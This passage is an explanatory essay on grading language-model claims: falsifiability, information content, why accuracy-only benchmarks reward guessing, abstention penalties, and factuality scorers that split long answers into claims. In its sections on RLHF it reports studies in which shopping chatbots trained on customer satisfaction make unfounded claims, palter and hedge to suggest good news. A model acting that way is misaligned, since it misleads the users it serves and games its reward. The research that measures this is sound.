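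A grader faces a milder version of the problem. For "the bank will cut rates before 1 July", the auxiliary assumptions are that the bank's announcements are genuine and that the grader has read them correctly. Both parties can agree beforehand to accept them. Popper compares this kind of acceptance to a jury's verdict. Jurors follow fixed rules to agree on a question of fact, and a court can still overturn their decision if they made a mistake.

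Claims of the form "there is an X" raise a different objection, because people can verify them but not refute them. Finding one unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but no search could prove that they don't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Popper rejected the rule that scientific statements must be verifiable partly because "unicorns exist" would pass. The entry *Popper, Karl Raimund (1902–1994)* confirms that such unrestricted statements are unempirical by his criterion. But it would be odd to deny a model credit for saying that a planet exists beyond Uranus, since people can verify this by observing Neptune.

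The best way to make an existence claim refutable is to limit the search. "There is a unicorn in this field" is easy to refute, and Popper used statements of the form "there is an X at Y" as the observations that refute theories. Chatbots often write sentences such as "there are studies linking coffee to longer life". A grader who finds one such study can mark this true, but a grader who finds none may not have looked hard enough. If the model has to name the study, a grader can usually check the claim with an hour in a library. Undated predictions are also existence claims, since "rates will eventually come down" means that rates will have fallen by some future day. A deadline limits the days that anyone has to check.

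Probabilities are the hardest case for Popper's criterion because a single outcome cannot refute them, as with the 70% forecast about rents, so only a set of forecasts can fail. Suppose that a model makes 100 forecasts at 70%, about unrelated events, and only 50 of the events happen. If the probabilities were right, a result that bad or worse would occur about once in 45,000 times. Because such a result is still possible, someone has to decide how improbable a result must be before it counts against the forecaster. The events must be unrelated because 100 forecasts that all depend on one election are not much better as a test than a single forecast.

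Logic can settle all these cases only after people agree on which assumptions to accept, where and how long to search, or how unlikely a run of results must be. Popper wrote that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", and the same holds for scoring. Whether a grader can mark a claim depends on the claim itself and on a procedure that both sides accepted before anyone knew the outcome. Specific wording, such as a date and a number, can shorten that procedure, but both sides still have to agree on one.

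### Measuring how much a claim says

A claim that passes this test may still say very little. "The bank's main rate will be below 50% in December" is falsifiable, dated and useless. What it lacks is content, which is how much a claim rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that for Popper content and probability vary inversely, so that science should prefer bold theories to safe ones. A logarithm turns this into a quantity:

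content(claim) = −log₂ P(claim)

Here P(claim) is the claim's probability before anyone looked at the evidence. Content is measured in bits, and a claim with a prior probability of one half has one bit of content. If two claims are independent, the probability that both are true is the product of their probabilities, so taking the logarithm makes their combined content the sum of their separate contents.

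For the birthday question that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong, treat every day of the year as equally likely.

| Claim about a birthday | Prior probability | Content in bits |
|---|---|---|
| It is sometime during the year. | 1 | 0 |
| It is in autumn. | 91/365 | 2.0 |
| It is in October. | 31/365 | 3.6 |
| It is on 15 June. | 1/365 | 8.5 |

The same calculation shows what was wrong with Forer's sketch. Thirty-eight of the 39 students agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. If that share is a fair estimate of how common the trait is, telling a student that they have it conveys about 0.04 bits. The statement that some of their aspirations were unrealistic would have conveyed 1.7 bits, but only 12 students accepted it.

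Low content and unfalsifiability are separate faults, though they often occur together. A claim that is true whatever happens has a prior probability of 1 and no content. "Several committee members privately want a cut" may have plenty of content and still be impossible to score. High content also doesn't indicate that a claim is true. "His birthday is 30 February" is impossible, so it has a prior probability of zero and therefore infinite content.

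The weak point of the definition is the prior, because people start with different information. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) estimates the prior by counting entries in Wikidata, a public database. Of the 12,352,844 people in it, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The paper divides a claim's content by the content of identifying a single person, which gives a score from 0 to 1. "Born in London" scores 0.39, "born in England" 0.28 and "is a person" 0. The people in Wikidata are not typical of humanity, and the count doesn't account for what the reader already knows, but anyone can repeat it and get a similar answer. The score also measures only how much a claim narrows down the possibilities, not whether it answers the question. For example, the day of the week on which Alan Turing was born doesn't tell a reader where he was born.

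### Rewarding truth alone

If a score counts only whether claims are true, a model is safest making no claims. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, including one about what happens to people who smash a mirror. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, and acknowledged that a model could therefore be perfectly truthful by answering "No comment" to every question. They chose this rule partly because they had no good way to tell whether a model "knew" an answer it had withheld.

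They dealt with this by having people judge separately whether each answer was informative. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, so nearly two thirds of its true answers told the reader little or nothing. A human participant scored 94% and 87%. Changing the instructions given to GPT-3 had a significant effect on how often it was truthful, but not on how often it was both truthful and informative. The more truthful versions probably just made fewer definite claims. These models are long obsolete, but the same thing could happen with any model scored on truth alone.

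### Paying for content

Scoring true claims by their information content and false claims as zero gives vague claims less credit, but it rewards guessing because a wrong answer loses no points. Under this rule, "sometime during the year" scores zero, a correct season scores 2 bits and a correct date scores 8.5.

Take a model that knows nothing about the person, so that its chance of being right equals the prior probability *p* of whatever it claims. Natural logarithms make the algebra easier and change only the unit. The expected score is

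E(*p*) = *p* × (−ln *p*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = −*p* ln *p*

The slope of this curve is −ln *p* − 1, which is zero when *p* = 1/e, or about 37%. The second derivative, −1/*p*, is always negative, so this is a maximum. In bits, the expected score is 0 for a certainty, 0.31 at 75%, 0.53 at 37% and 0.33 at 10%. A model with no information about Adam Kalai would maximize its expected score by naming a span covering 37% of the year, such as 1 January to 14 May. Such an answer would be wrong 63% of the time, and this example is wrong because the correct date falls outside the span.

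Partial knowledge strengthens the incentive to guess. A model that is 90% sure the answer is autumn can expect 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 bits for answering "autumn". A correct specific date scores 8.5 bits, so giving one has a higher expected score if the model is more than 21% sure of it. A model trained on this score would learn to give specific dates even when it expected them to be wrong nearly four times out of five.

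A penalty for false claims discourages some guessing, but not all of it. Because −*p* ln *p* is never greater than 1 − *p*, a penalty of one unit on the natural-logarithm scale, about 1.44 bits, removes any expected gain from guessing on the prior alone. The model that is 90% sure of autumn would still prefer to give a date once it was about 31% sure of it. Discouraging that guess takes a larger penalty, and someone has to choose its size by judging how bad a false answer is compared with a missing one, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

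### How people make the trade

People face the same choice whenever they estimate something. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes it as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and examines it in three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. A coarse estimate is more likely to contain the truth but gives the listener less information. If a town has 10,400 inhabitants, an estimate of "between 9,000 and 10,000" is wrong, but it is more useful for planning a bus service than the correct estimate "between 1,000 and 100,000".

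A score that marks each range as right or wrong would rank the first higher. Allowing for near misses is easy with numbers, because subtraction gives the size of the error, but much harder with statements in general. Popper tried to define when one theory is closer to the truth than another by comparing their true and false consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Miller and Pavel Tichý showed independently in 1974 that his definitions could not rank false theories. A false theory with more content than its rival has more true consequences but also more false ones. There is still no simple rule for how much credit to give a detailed but mistaken paragraph.

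Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise their answers should be, and found that they often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified. This was most common when they knew little, because any answer they were sure of would have been too vague to be useful. When "don't know" was available, people could use it to avoid choosing between an answer they doubted and one that was too vague. Forcing an answer may therefore produce false precision even from someone who knows how little they know.

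Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue in a blog post that people who guess are trying to be informative as well as accurate, so a precise error may not be a sign of overconfidence, the common explanation. Asked who would win the Republican nomination, a person might say "Trump" while knowing that "Trump or DeSantis" was more likely to be right. Yaniv and Foster (1997) similarly argue that researchers studying the ranges people give for unknown quantities should consider what the listener needs as well as how often the ranges contain the truth. When a language model gives a wrong date, it may have been too confident in that date, or training may have rewarded specific replies.

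### Answers at several levels of detail

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born and got replies that included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the year is right. They built a set of about 12,000 questions with correct answers listed from most to least specific, such as "Rhodes University", "Makhanda, South Africa" and "South Africa". To produce less specific answers, they proposed sampling several replies from the model, then having a model state what the replies have in common.

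About half of the ordinary answers from a medium-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 were wrong. Instructing the model to say "I don't know" when it lacked the answer reduced errors to a little over a third but left about 20% of questions unanswered. Combining several replies reduced errors by a similar amount and left only 7% unanswered, with about 20% of the answers correct but coarse. An ordinary test would have marked these coarse answers wrong and understated the model's knowledge.

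Yona and colleagues' measure of informativeness gives less credit for each step down the list, but it gives zero to both an error and "I don't know", so a wrong guess carries no penalty, as in the 1/e calculation. They also report accuracy, which exposes a model that guesses wildly, but neither number is enough to tell whether a coarse answer reflects knowledge. They point out that a model could guess "Russia" for someone with a Russian-sounding name. The model's prior for Russia was already high for that person, so the correct answer carries less information than it would if every country were equally likely.

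A model can make the same adjustment to each claim in a longer answer. Google's chatbot Bard once said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Goren and colleagues note that without "very first" the statement would have been true and still worth making. Their method asks a model how confident it is in each claim and replaces the doubtful ones with more general versions. Across five models, this left fewer errors than deleting the doubtful claims, for the same amount of retained content. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) also rewrites uncertain claims as less specific ones and finds that, as expected, factual accuracy rises as specificity falls on two sets of short questions.

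Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to choose how detailed an answer to give. For each question about where or when a well-known person was born or died, they sampled 20 replies and found the most detailed answer that at least 16 of them supported. They trained the model to give that answer, or to say "I don't know" if the replies had too little in common. Agreement among replies is an imperfect measure of knowledge, since a model can repeat the same mistake 20 times.

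Their score gives −1 for a wrong answer, 0 for no answer, and between 0 and 1 for a correct one, based on the logarithm of how far it narrows down a period of 1,000 years. A correct century is worth 0.18, a correct year 0.54 and a correct day 1. The table shows results on dates for two small models, along with a simple alternative in which Ellinger and Groh reduced every answer to one fixed level of precision. They chose that level after seeing the test results, which favours the alternative.

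| Model | Version | Accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Original | 13.8% | −0.74 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Cut back to the century | 87.1% | 0.03 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Trained to adapt | 56.0% | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Original | 38.4% | −0.24 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Cut back to the year | 74.5% | 0.15 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Trained to adapt | 69.5% | 0.30 |

Despite being right 87.1% of the time, the century version of LFM2.5 scored barely better than if it had given no answers. A correct century earns so few points on this scale that a model has to be right about 85% of the time just to match the score for saying nothing. The adapted version was right much less often but scored the same, because its correct answers were more specific. Training did not help everywhere. Gemma 4 31B, the largest model tested, scored 0.16 on dates after training, compared with 0.30 when its answers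 were simply cut back to the year.

Outside dates and places, Ellinger and Groh had no such scale. They compared answers in pairs instead, under a rule that a correct answer beats no answer, no answer beats a wrong one, and the more detailed of two correct answers wins. They then tested the models against a competitor that gave only generic replies, such as "an author" to a question about who wrote a book. It won more often than it lost against all four models, before and after training. The rule doesn't measure how much information an answer gives, so a reply that anyone could give without knowing which book was meant beats every wrong name.

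## What training and grading reward

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. When people rate answers by how much they like them, a model can also score well with pleasing answers that claim very little. Developers use both kinds of score, which rewards both definite claims that may be false and vague claims that nobody can check.

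### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

The argument about guessing comes from Kalai and colleagues and takes only a few steps.

1. The grader gives 1 for a response that matches the reference answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".
2. The model isn't sure which response will match, so each candidate has some probability *p* of being right.
3. The expected score for giving a candidate is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.
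4. At least one candidate has a probability above zero, so the best guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

If a correct answer scores 1 and any other response scores 0, guessing a random date for Adam Kalai's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, or about 0.003, while answering "I don't know" scores 0.

Suppose two models have learned the same facts, but one declines to answer when it is unsure and the other guesses. The guesser will have higher accuracy on any test long enough for a few guesses to succeed, although it is less trustworthy. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made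 far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

This way of marking is very common. Kalai and colleagues (2025) looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to score answers from 1 to 10, and under its rubric "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. Letting models search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

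The argument proves which answers score best, but not how much of the false information in chatbots' replies comes from developers optimizing for these tests. That depends on how hard they optimize. Kalai and his co-authors think benchmark scores influence the choice of data, training methods and models. This is plausible, but a proof about expected scores cannot establish it.

### A penalty for errors

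Deducting points for errors is an old idea, and several national exams do it or used to. Kalai and his co-authors set the size of the deduction from a confidence threshold *t*, the level of confidence above which an answer is worth giving. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and an error scores −*t*/(1 − *t*). A model whose answer has probability *p* of being correct can then expect

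E = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is better than abstaining when E is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* turns this condition into *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Both sides contain −*pt*, which cancels and leaves *p* > *t*.

For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, a slip that the 2026 paper corrects.)

| Chance that the answer is correct | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 | Best choice with the penalty |
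|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | "I don't know" |

Grading can create the same incentive without negative marks. If an error scores 0 and "I don't know" scores 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version, which gives 1 − *t* for a correct answer and −*t* for an error, so the expected score is *p* − *t*. It also notes that the rule gives a model a reason to act on its chance of being right but doesn't ensure that the model knows that chance.

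Kalai and his co-authors want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, which they call an open rubric. Otherwise a model has to guess whether the grader prefers bold or cautious answers, and no single policy will be best for every grader. Stating the penalty lets the same model guess in a quiz and hold back when a mistake would count heavily against it.

To catch errors, each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the average score before and after adding this check.

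| Model | Accuracy, no penalty stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 before, 0.61 after | 0.46 before, 0.55 after |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 before, 0.42 after | 0.18 before, 0.30 after |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 before, 0.36 after | 0.22 before, 0.26 after |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 before, 0.34 after | 0.14 before, 0.17 after |

The check prevented errors in all four models, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. It helped all four when the stated penalty was 1. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is lower than a program would have scored by replying "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

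#### Whether models follow the penalty

Kalai and colleagues found that models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but the negative scores show that they still didn't abstain nearly enough. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes worse results on a test called RiskEval, where the abstention rate hardly changed with the penalty. Applying a cutoff afterwards to the models' stated confidence improved their scores, so that confidence contained useful information about their errors that their abstentions didn't reflect. The paper also describes an experiment in which telling models to abstain when unsure had a larger effect than changing the size of the penalty.

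Training on the rule doesn't necessarily fix this. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier attempt trained a model on prompts with many different thresholds, but its rate of false answers was much the same at all of them. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead has the model state a probability and averages the reward over many thresholds. The result is a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average reward when the stated probability is honest.

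#### Who uses penalties

By 2026 a few benchmarks and laboratories had adopted scores of this kind. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) names two benchmarks that take abstention into account, AA-Omniscience and FACTS. It adds that older projects such as HELM and TruthfulQA measure related qualities but don't score abstention as a separate action on a leaderboard. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" that adds 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for an error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. OpenAI's published specification for its models' behavior ranks a correct answer above abstention and abstention above a wrong answer, but Kalai and his co-authors point out that it gives no numbers.

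The size of the penalty for wrong answers can determine whether a model scores above or below one that answers nothing. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 got 57% of AA-Omniscience right, the highest accuracy recorded on it at the time, with a "hallucination rate" of 86%. These add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of all the questions. If the second is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, the model was wrong on about 37% of the whole test. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would then give it a score of 20 out of 100. Subtracting three would give it −54, while a model that answered nothing would get zero.

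#### Penalties and longer answers

All these tests compare short answers with a reference answer. The rule becomes harder to apply when an answer can be vague. Suppose a model is 20% sure of a date and 90% sure that it falls in autumn, and that a correct answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 3. The date has an expected score of −2.2. If the grader accepts any true answer, "autumn" has an expected score of 0.6, and "sometime during the year" always earns the full point. A penalty for errors therefore makes uninformative answers more attractive unless the question specifies how precise an answer must be.

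Grading a long answer as wrong because it contains one false claim can discourage useful answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a biography could be graded this way, although they think it would be natural to consider how many errors it contains. If a biography has 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all 20 are true is only 36%. Under this rule, a model that should answer only when it is at least 75% confident would have to refuse to write it. Each claim would need to be about 98.6% likely to be true for the biography to meet that threshold. Most readers would rather have 19 true claims and one mistake than no biography.

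### What approval rewards

When a rater's approval replaces the reference answer, it is less obvious which kind of answer training rewards. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that RLHF rewards a confident tone, because raters like complete, polished replies and mark down admissions of ignorance. His example is a chatbot that tells a customer to expect a package in three to five business days, though it has no access to shipping records. The paper is a philosophical argument and contains no experiments.

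*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", which is speech produced without regard to whether it is true. It differs from lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. The paper distinguishes four kinds. The last column of the table below shows whether a grader could mark each kind of claim, as discussed in earlier sections.

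| Kind | Meaning | Example | Could a grader mark it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent wording with no substance | A red car combines style, charm and adventure. | No, it says almost nothing |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers and unnamed authorities in place of a firm statement | Studies suggest that a product may help in some cases. | Hardly |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | A fund has had strong returns (but carries high risks). | Yes, as true |
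| Unverified claims | Confident statements without evidence | A drone service greatly reduces delivery times. | Often, with the right records |

A rise in "bullshit" can include a rise in paltering, which is using true statements to mislead, so it is not always a rise in claims that nobody can check. A grader who checked each sentence for truth would give paltering full marks.

#### The Marketplace experiment

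The main test, Marketplace, has 1,200 scenarios in an imaginary online shop. A customer sees three products and their prices, and wants one particular feature, such as a HEPA filter in a vacuum cleaner. The chatbot has a table of eight attributes for each product, sometimes with gaps. The customer can't see the table, so they have to ask the chatbot.

Liang and his co-authors compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF. The trained versions came from an earlier paper. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had rewarded them for the customer's satisfaction at the end of the chat. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and gave the ratings used for training, rather than people.

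One experiment used three versions of each scenario, in which the table showed that the cheapest product had the desired feature, showed that it didn't, or left this unspecified. When the table left it unspecified, Llama-3-8b conveyed the uncertainty 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% after. Unsupported claims that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the table showed that the feature was missing, false claims that it was present rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

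The model hadn't simply lost the information. Liang and his co-authors also asked it directly, in a multiple-choice question, whether the product had the feature, and took the probability of its answer as its belief. Training changed what the model told customers much more than it changed these beliefs. Their Bullshit Index measures the gap:

BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

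Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claimed were true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claimed were false, σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it claimed were true. The quantity *r* is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim.

Suppose a model believes that four statements have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of being true. If it affirms the first two and denies the others, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it affirms the first and third and denies the others, *r* is 0.14 and the index is 0.86. If it denies the first two and affirms the others, *r* is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01, because a model that consistently lies still bases its claims on what it believes.

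In the Marketplace test, the index rose by 0.285 after training. The index is undefined for a model that affirms everything, because a correlation needs some variation in the claims. It also treats every claim as a yes or a no, so it can't measure hedging. Figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini elsewhere in the paper don't fit the formula. For example, a correlation of −0.48 should give an index of 0.52, but the paper lists 0.952. One of the two numbers probably has a misplaced decimal point.

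#### Evasive language after training

A model judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, then checked replies to three sets of questions for the four kinds of bullshit. BullshitEval has 2,400 scenarios in which a chatbot plays one of 100 roles, such as a salesperson selling a car whose engine misfires. Political Neutrality covers political opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories. The table gives the increases that Liang and his co-authors report after RLHF. The figures for BullshitEval and Political Neutrality are approximate.

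| Kind | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

In the Marketplace test, more than 80% of replies after training got the top satisfaction rating. The increases were much larger than in other tests, as expected, because the models had trained on the same kind of shopping conversation.

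Weasel words and unfounded confidence increased together, which seems odd if approval rewards only one of them. One of the printed conversations suggests an explanation. A customer wanted a television with HDR, a display feature, but the table didn't specify whether any of the three sets had it. Before training, the model said it had no information about HDR, though it still leaned towards one set. After training, it described two of the televisions as "likely to have HDR capability". Both replies contain hedges, but the second uses them to suggest good news without promising it. Raters seem to reward what the customer hopes to hear, whether it is stated firmly or vaguely, and to penalize a plain "not specified". If so, DeVilling is right about admissions of ignorance, but raters can like a hedge when it suggests good news.

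Evasive language is also common in models that had no such training in a shop. On questions of political opinion, the share of replies containing weasel words ranged from 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83% for GPT-4o-mini. On one set of questions about conspiracy theories, GPT-4o-mini used them in 91% of replies. Telling models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's increased all four kinds on BullshitEval, including a 13.9% rise in weasel words for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

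#### How far to trust these rates

The figures for political topics are hard to interpret because the judge's instructions list words such as "some", "many", "might" and "could" as signs of weasel wording. An accurate reply about a disputed policy will contain several of these words. The instructions don't distinguish a model that dodges a question from one that correctly reports that people disagree.

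People couldn't separate them reliably either. Ten participants labelled each of 30 replies for each kind of bullshit, and Liang and his co-authors measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Alpha was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. Alpha can be low when nearly all items deserve the same label, so 0.03 may overstate the disagreement, but it gives little reason to trust the count.

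The model judge matched the participants' majority label for weasel words on 83.3% of replies, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.21. The participants also barely agreed with one another, so their majority label is a weak standard. Where at least 80% of them agreed, the judge's label always matched theirs. In a second study, participants saw the judge's reasoning first, and 90% of their responses accepted its labels for weasel words. Liang and his co-authors acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably swayed the participants.

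They also estimated how much each kind of language harmed customers' decisions. They scored buying a product without the required feature as −1, buying nothing as 0 and a good purchase as up to 1. Before training, weasel words lowered the score by 0.15, with the other three kinds held constant. After training, the estimate was +0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Paltering became more harmful, from −0.49 to −0.89, while unverified claims stayed at about −0.5. Customers seem to have lost more from what the chatbot left out or made up than from its qualifiers.

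The Marketplace results are good evidence that a reward for immediate satisfaction can make a small model mislead customers, because the attribute table shows which claims were unfounded. The evidence that RLHF in general makes models vaguer is much weaker, because it relies on labels that people barely agree about and a reward that ignored accuracy. The commercial models in the study also date from early 2025 or before, so models from 2026 may use weasel words at different rates. The SimpleQA results show that some newer models still guess too much, but they don't measure evasive wording.

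### Feedback after the consequences

A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation is rating a prediction of how the purchase will turn out. If the customer ordered a television, for example, it hasn't arrived yet, and the chatbot has just influenced what the customer expects from it. The method in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation) postpones the rating.

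1. The customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, for example that the television turns out to lack HDR.
3. The customer, or a model playing the customer, rates the conversation with this outcome in view.
4. The developers train the chatbot on these ratings.

The chatbot can still raise the customer's hopes, but this no longer improves its score, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what it said. If the television lacks HDR, the customer ends up disappointed whether the chatbot said "likely to have HDR" or "has HDR". This removes much of the reward for weasel words without anyone having to identify them.

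Liang and colleagues tested the method with 200 participants, who shopped with a version of Llama-3-8b trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. They measured utility on the same scale as before, and a suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $363 for a vacuum cleaner when the cheapest suitable one costs $302 scores 0.83.

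| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

At the end of the chat, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, although the one trained on hindsight ratings was much more useful. The one trained on immediate ratings scored below 0, the score for buying nothing, so it was worse than no chatbot for someone who would otherwise have bought nothing. Training on hindsight ratings also helped a little outside shopping. On the TrustLLM benchmark's tests of false statements, the average score was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

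The training was as narrow as in the bullshit study, using small models and a language model to play the customers. In the experiment with people, participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. They would therefore not have marked down a chatbot for talking them out of a good purchase, and they could have missed an overcautious reply for the same reason.

The simulated shop also has a table that settles whether the customer got the right product, and most questions have nothing like it. Liang and his co-authors prove that hindsight reduces the incentive to mislead even when the outcomes come from the AI's own model of the world, but those outcomes can still be wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that a central bank will cut interest rates, a chatbot trained on its simulations gets credit for the same mistake. Waiting for the bank's decision would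 avoid this but could take months.

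## Checkable claims in long answers

A grader can check most of a biography immediately because the facts are already on record. But a long answer usually mixes claims that a grader could look up with opinions, advice and figures of speech. Since 2023, researchers have mostly handled this mix by splitting the answer into separate claims and checking each one against Wikipedia or a web search.

Suppose a model writes about Marie Curie that "she won a Nobel Prize in 1903 and inspired everyone who met her".

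1. Extract the claims. A language model splits the sentence into "she won a Nobel Prize in 1903" and "she inspired everyone who met her".
2. Restore missing context. "She" becomes "Marie Curie", because a search for "she" would find nothing useful.
3. Decide which claims are checkable. The grader keeps the prize and sets aside the inspiration.
4. Search for evidence about each remaining claim.
5. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive.
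6. Combine the labels into a score for the whole answer.

Sewon Min and colleagues introduced an early version, FActScore, in 2023. It split biographies into short facts and reported the share that Wikipedia supported, but it lacked steps 2 and 3. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a claim FActScore extracted about "his notable film credits", which doesn't identify the man. SAFE, from 2024, used Google Search, rewrote vague references and dropped irrelevant claims. It still treated all the remaining claims as checkable, and its extracted claims included "I am 1000% better".

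Song and colleagues' method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as claims that describe a single event or state, with all the modifiers needed to identify what they refer to in the real world. The extracting model sees a few neighbouring sentences so that it can restore context, and it is instructed to skip advice, fiction and opinion. Three annotators preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments.

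When annotators checked 320 extracted claims against search results, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for only 2.8%. The results were inconclusive for almost all the others. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so that label usually means that ten search results did not settle the claim, not that it was shown to be false.

VeriScore is also slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, estimate that it needs about 60 searches and model calls, taking 100 seconds, to score a 14-sentence answer. They trained a small model to extract and label all the claims in one pass, which was 6.6 times faster. The small model's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's, but it gave only 66% of VeriScore's claims the same label, gave about 18% a different one and missed 15%. It learned from VeriScore's output, so agreement between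 the two is not evidence that either is right.

### Sentences that are hard to split

"Tesla is very successful" seems to meet VeriScore's definition because it describes a state. But "very successful" has no threshold, and it could refer to profits, sales or the share price. Rajendhran and colleagues' version of the definition excludes subjective opinions, which would probably rule the sentence out, but extractors don't apply such rules reliably. VeriScore extracted "Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing global landscape" as a verifiable claim, then found no support for it. Song and colleagues suggest that the evidence would have to come from a large body of documents, but no number of documents would settle what counts as a competitive edge.

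A grader can also be too generous with vague claims. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) found in *MedScore*, a method for medical answers, that the checking model sometimes accepted overly general claims because many documents seemed relevant to them. "Tesla is very successful" could therefore pass or fail depending on what the search returns. Replacing it with "Tesla made a profit in 2023" would make it checkable, but would add a claim that the answer didn't contain. In *DecMetrics*, Huang (2025) warns about such silent changes. If an answer gives the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty and the model that splits the answer into claims writes down the right one, the answer gets credit for a fact it got wrong.

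Causal sentences pose a different problem, because their parts can all be true when the link between them is false. "Ice cream sales rise in summer, which makes more people drown" splits into "ice cream sales rise in summer" and "more people drown in summer". Both claims are true, so the sentence scores two out of two, even though hot weather explains both increases and ice cream sales don't cause drownings.

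Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation. Confirming the victory and the reputation doesn't confirm that the victory strengthened the reputation. They keep such sentences whole, although a search rarely settles the resulting claims. VeriScore marked a claim about Japanese people seeing stuffed tigers before the Meiji era as unsupported because no search result mentioned both the tigers and the era. Leaving a claim unsettled is still better than giving full marks to a false explanation, as long as the report separates "inconclusive" from "false".

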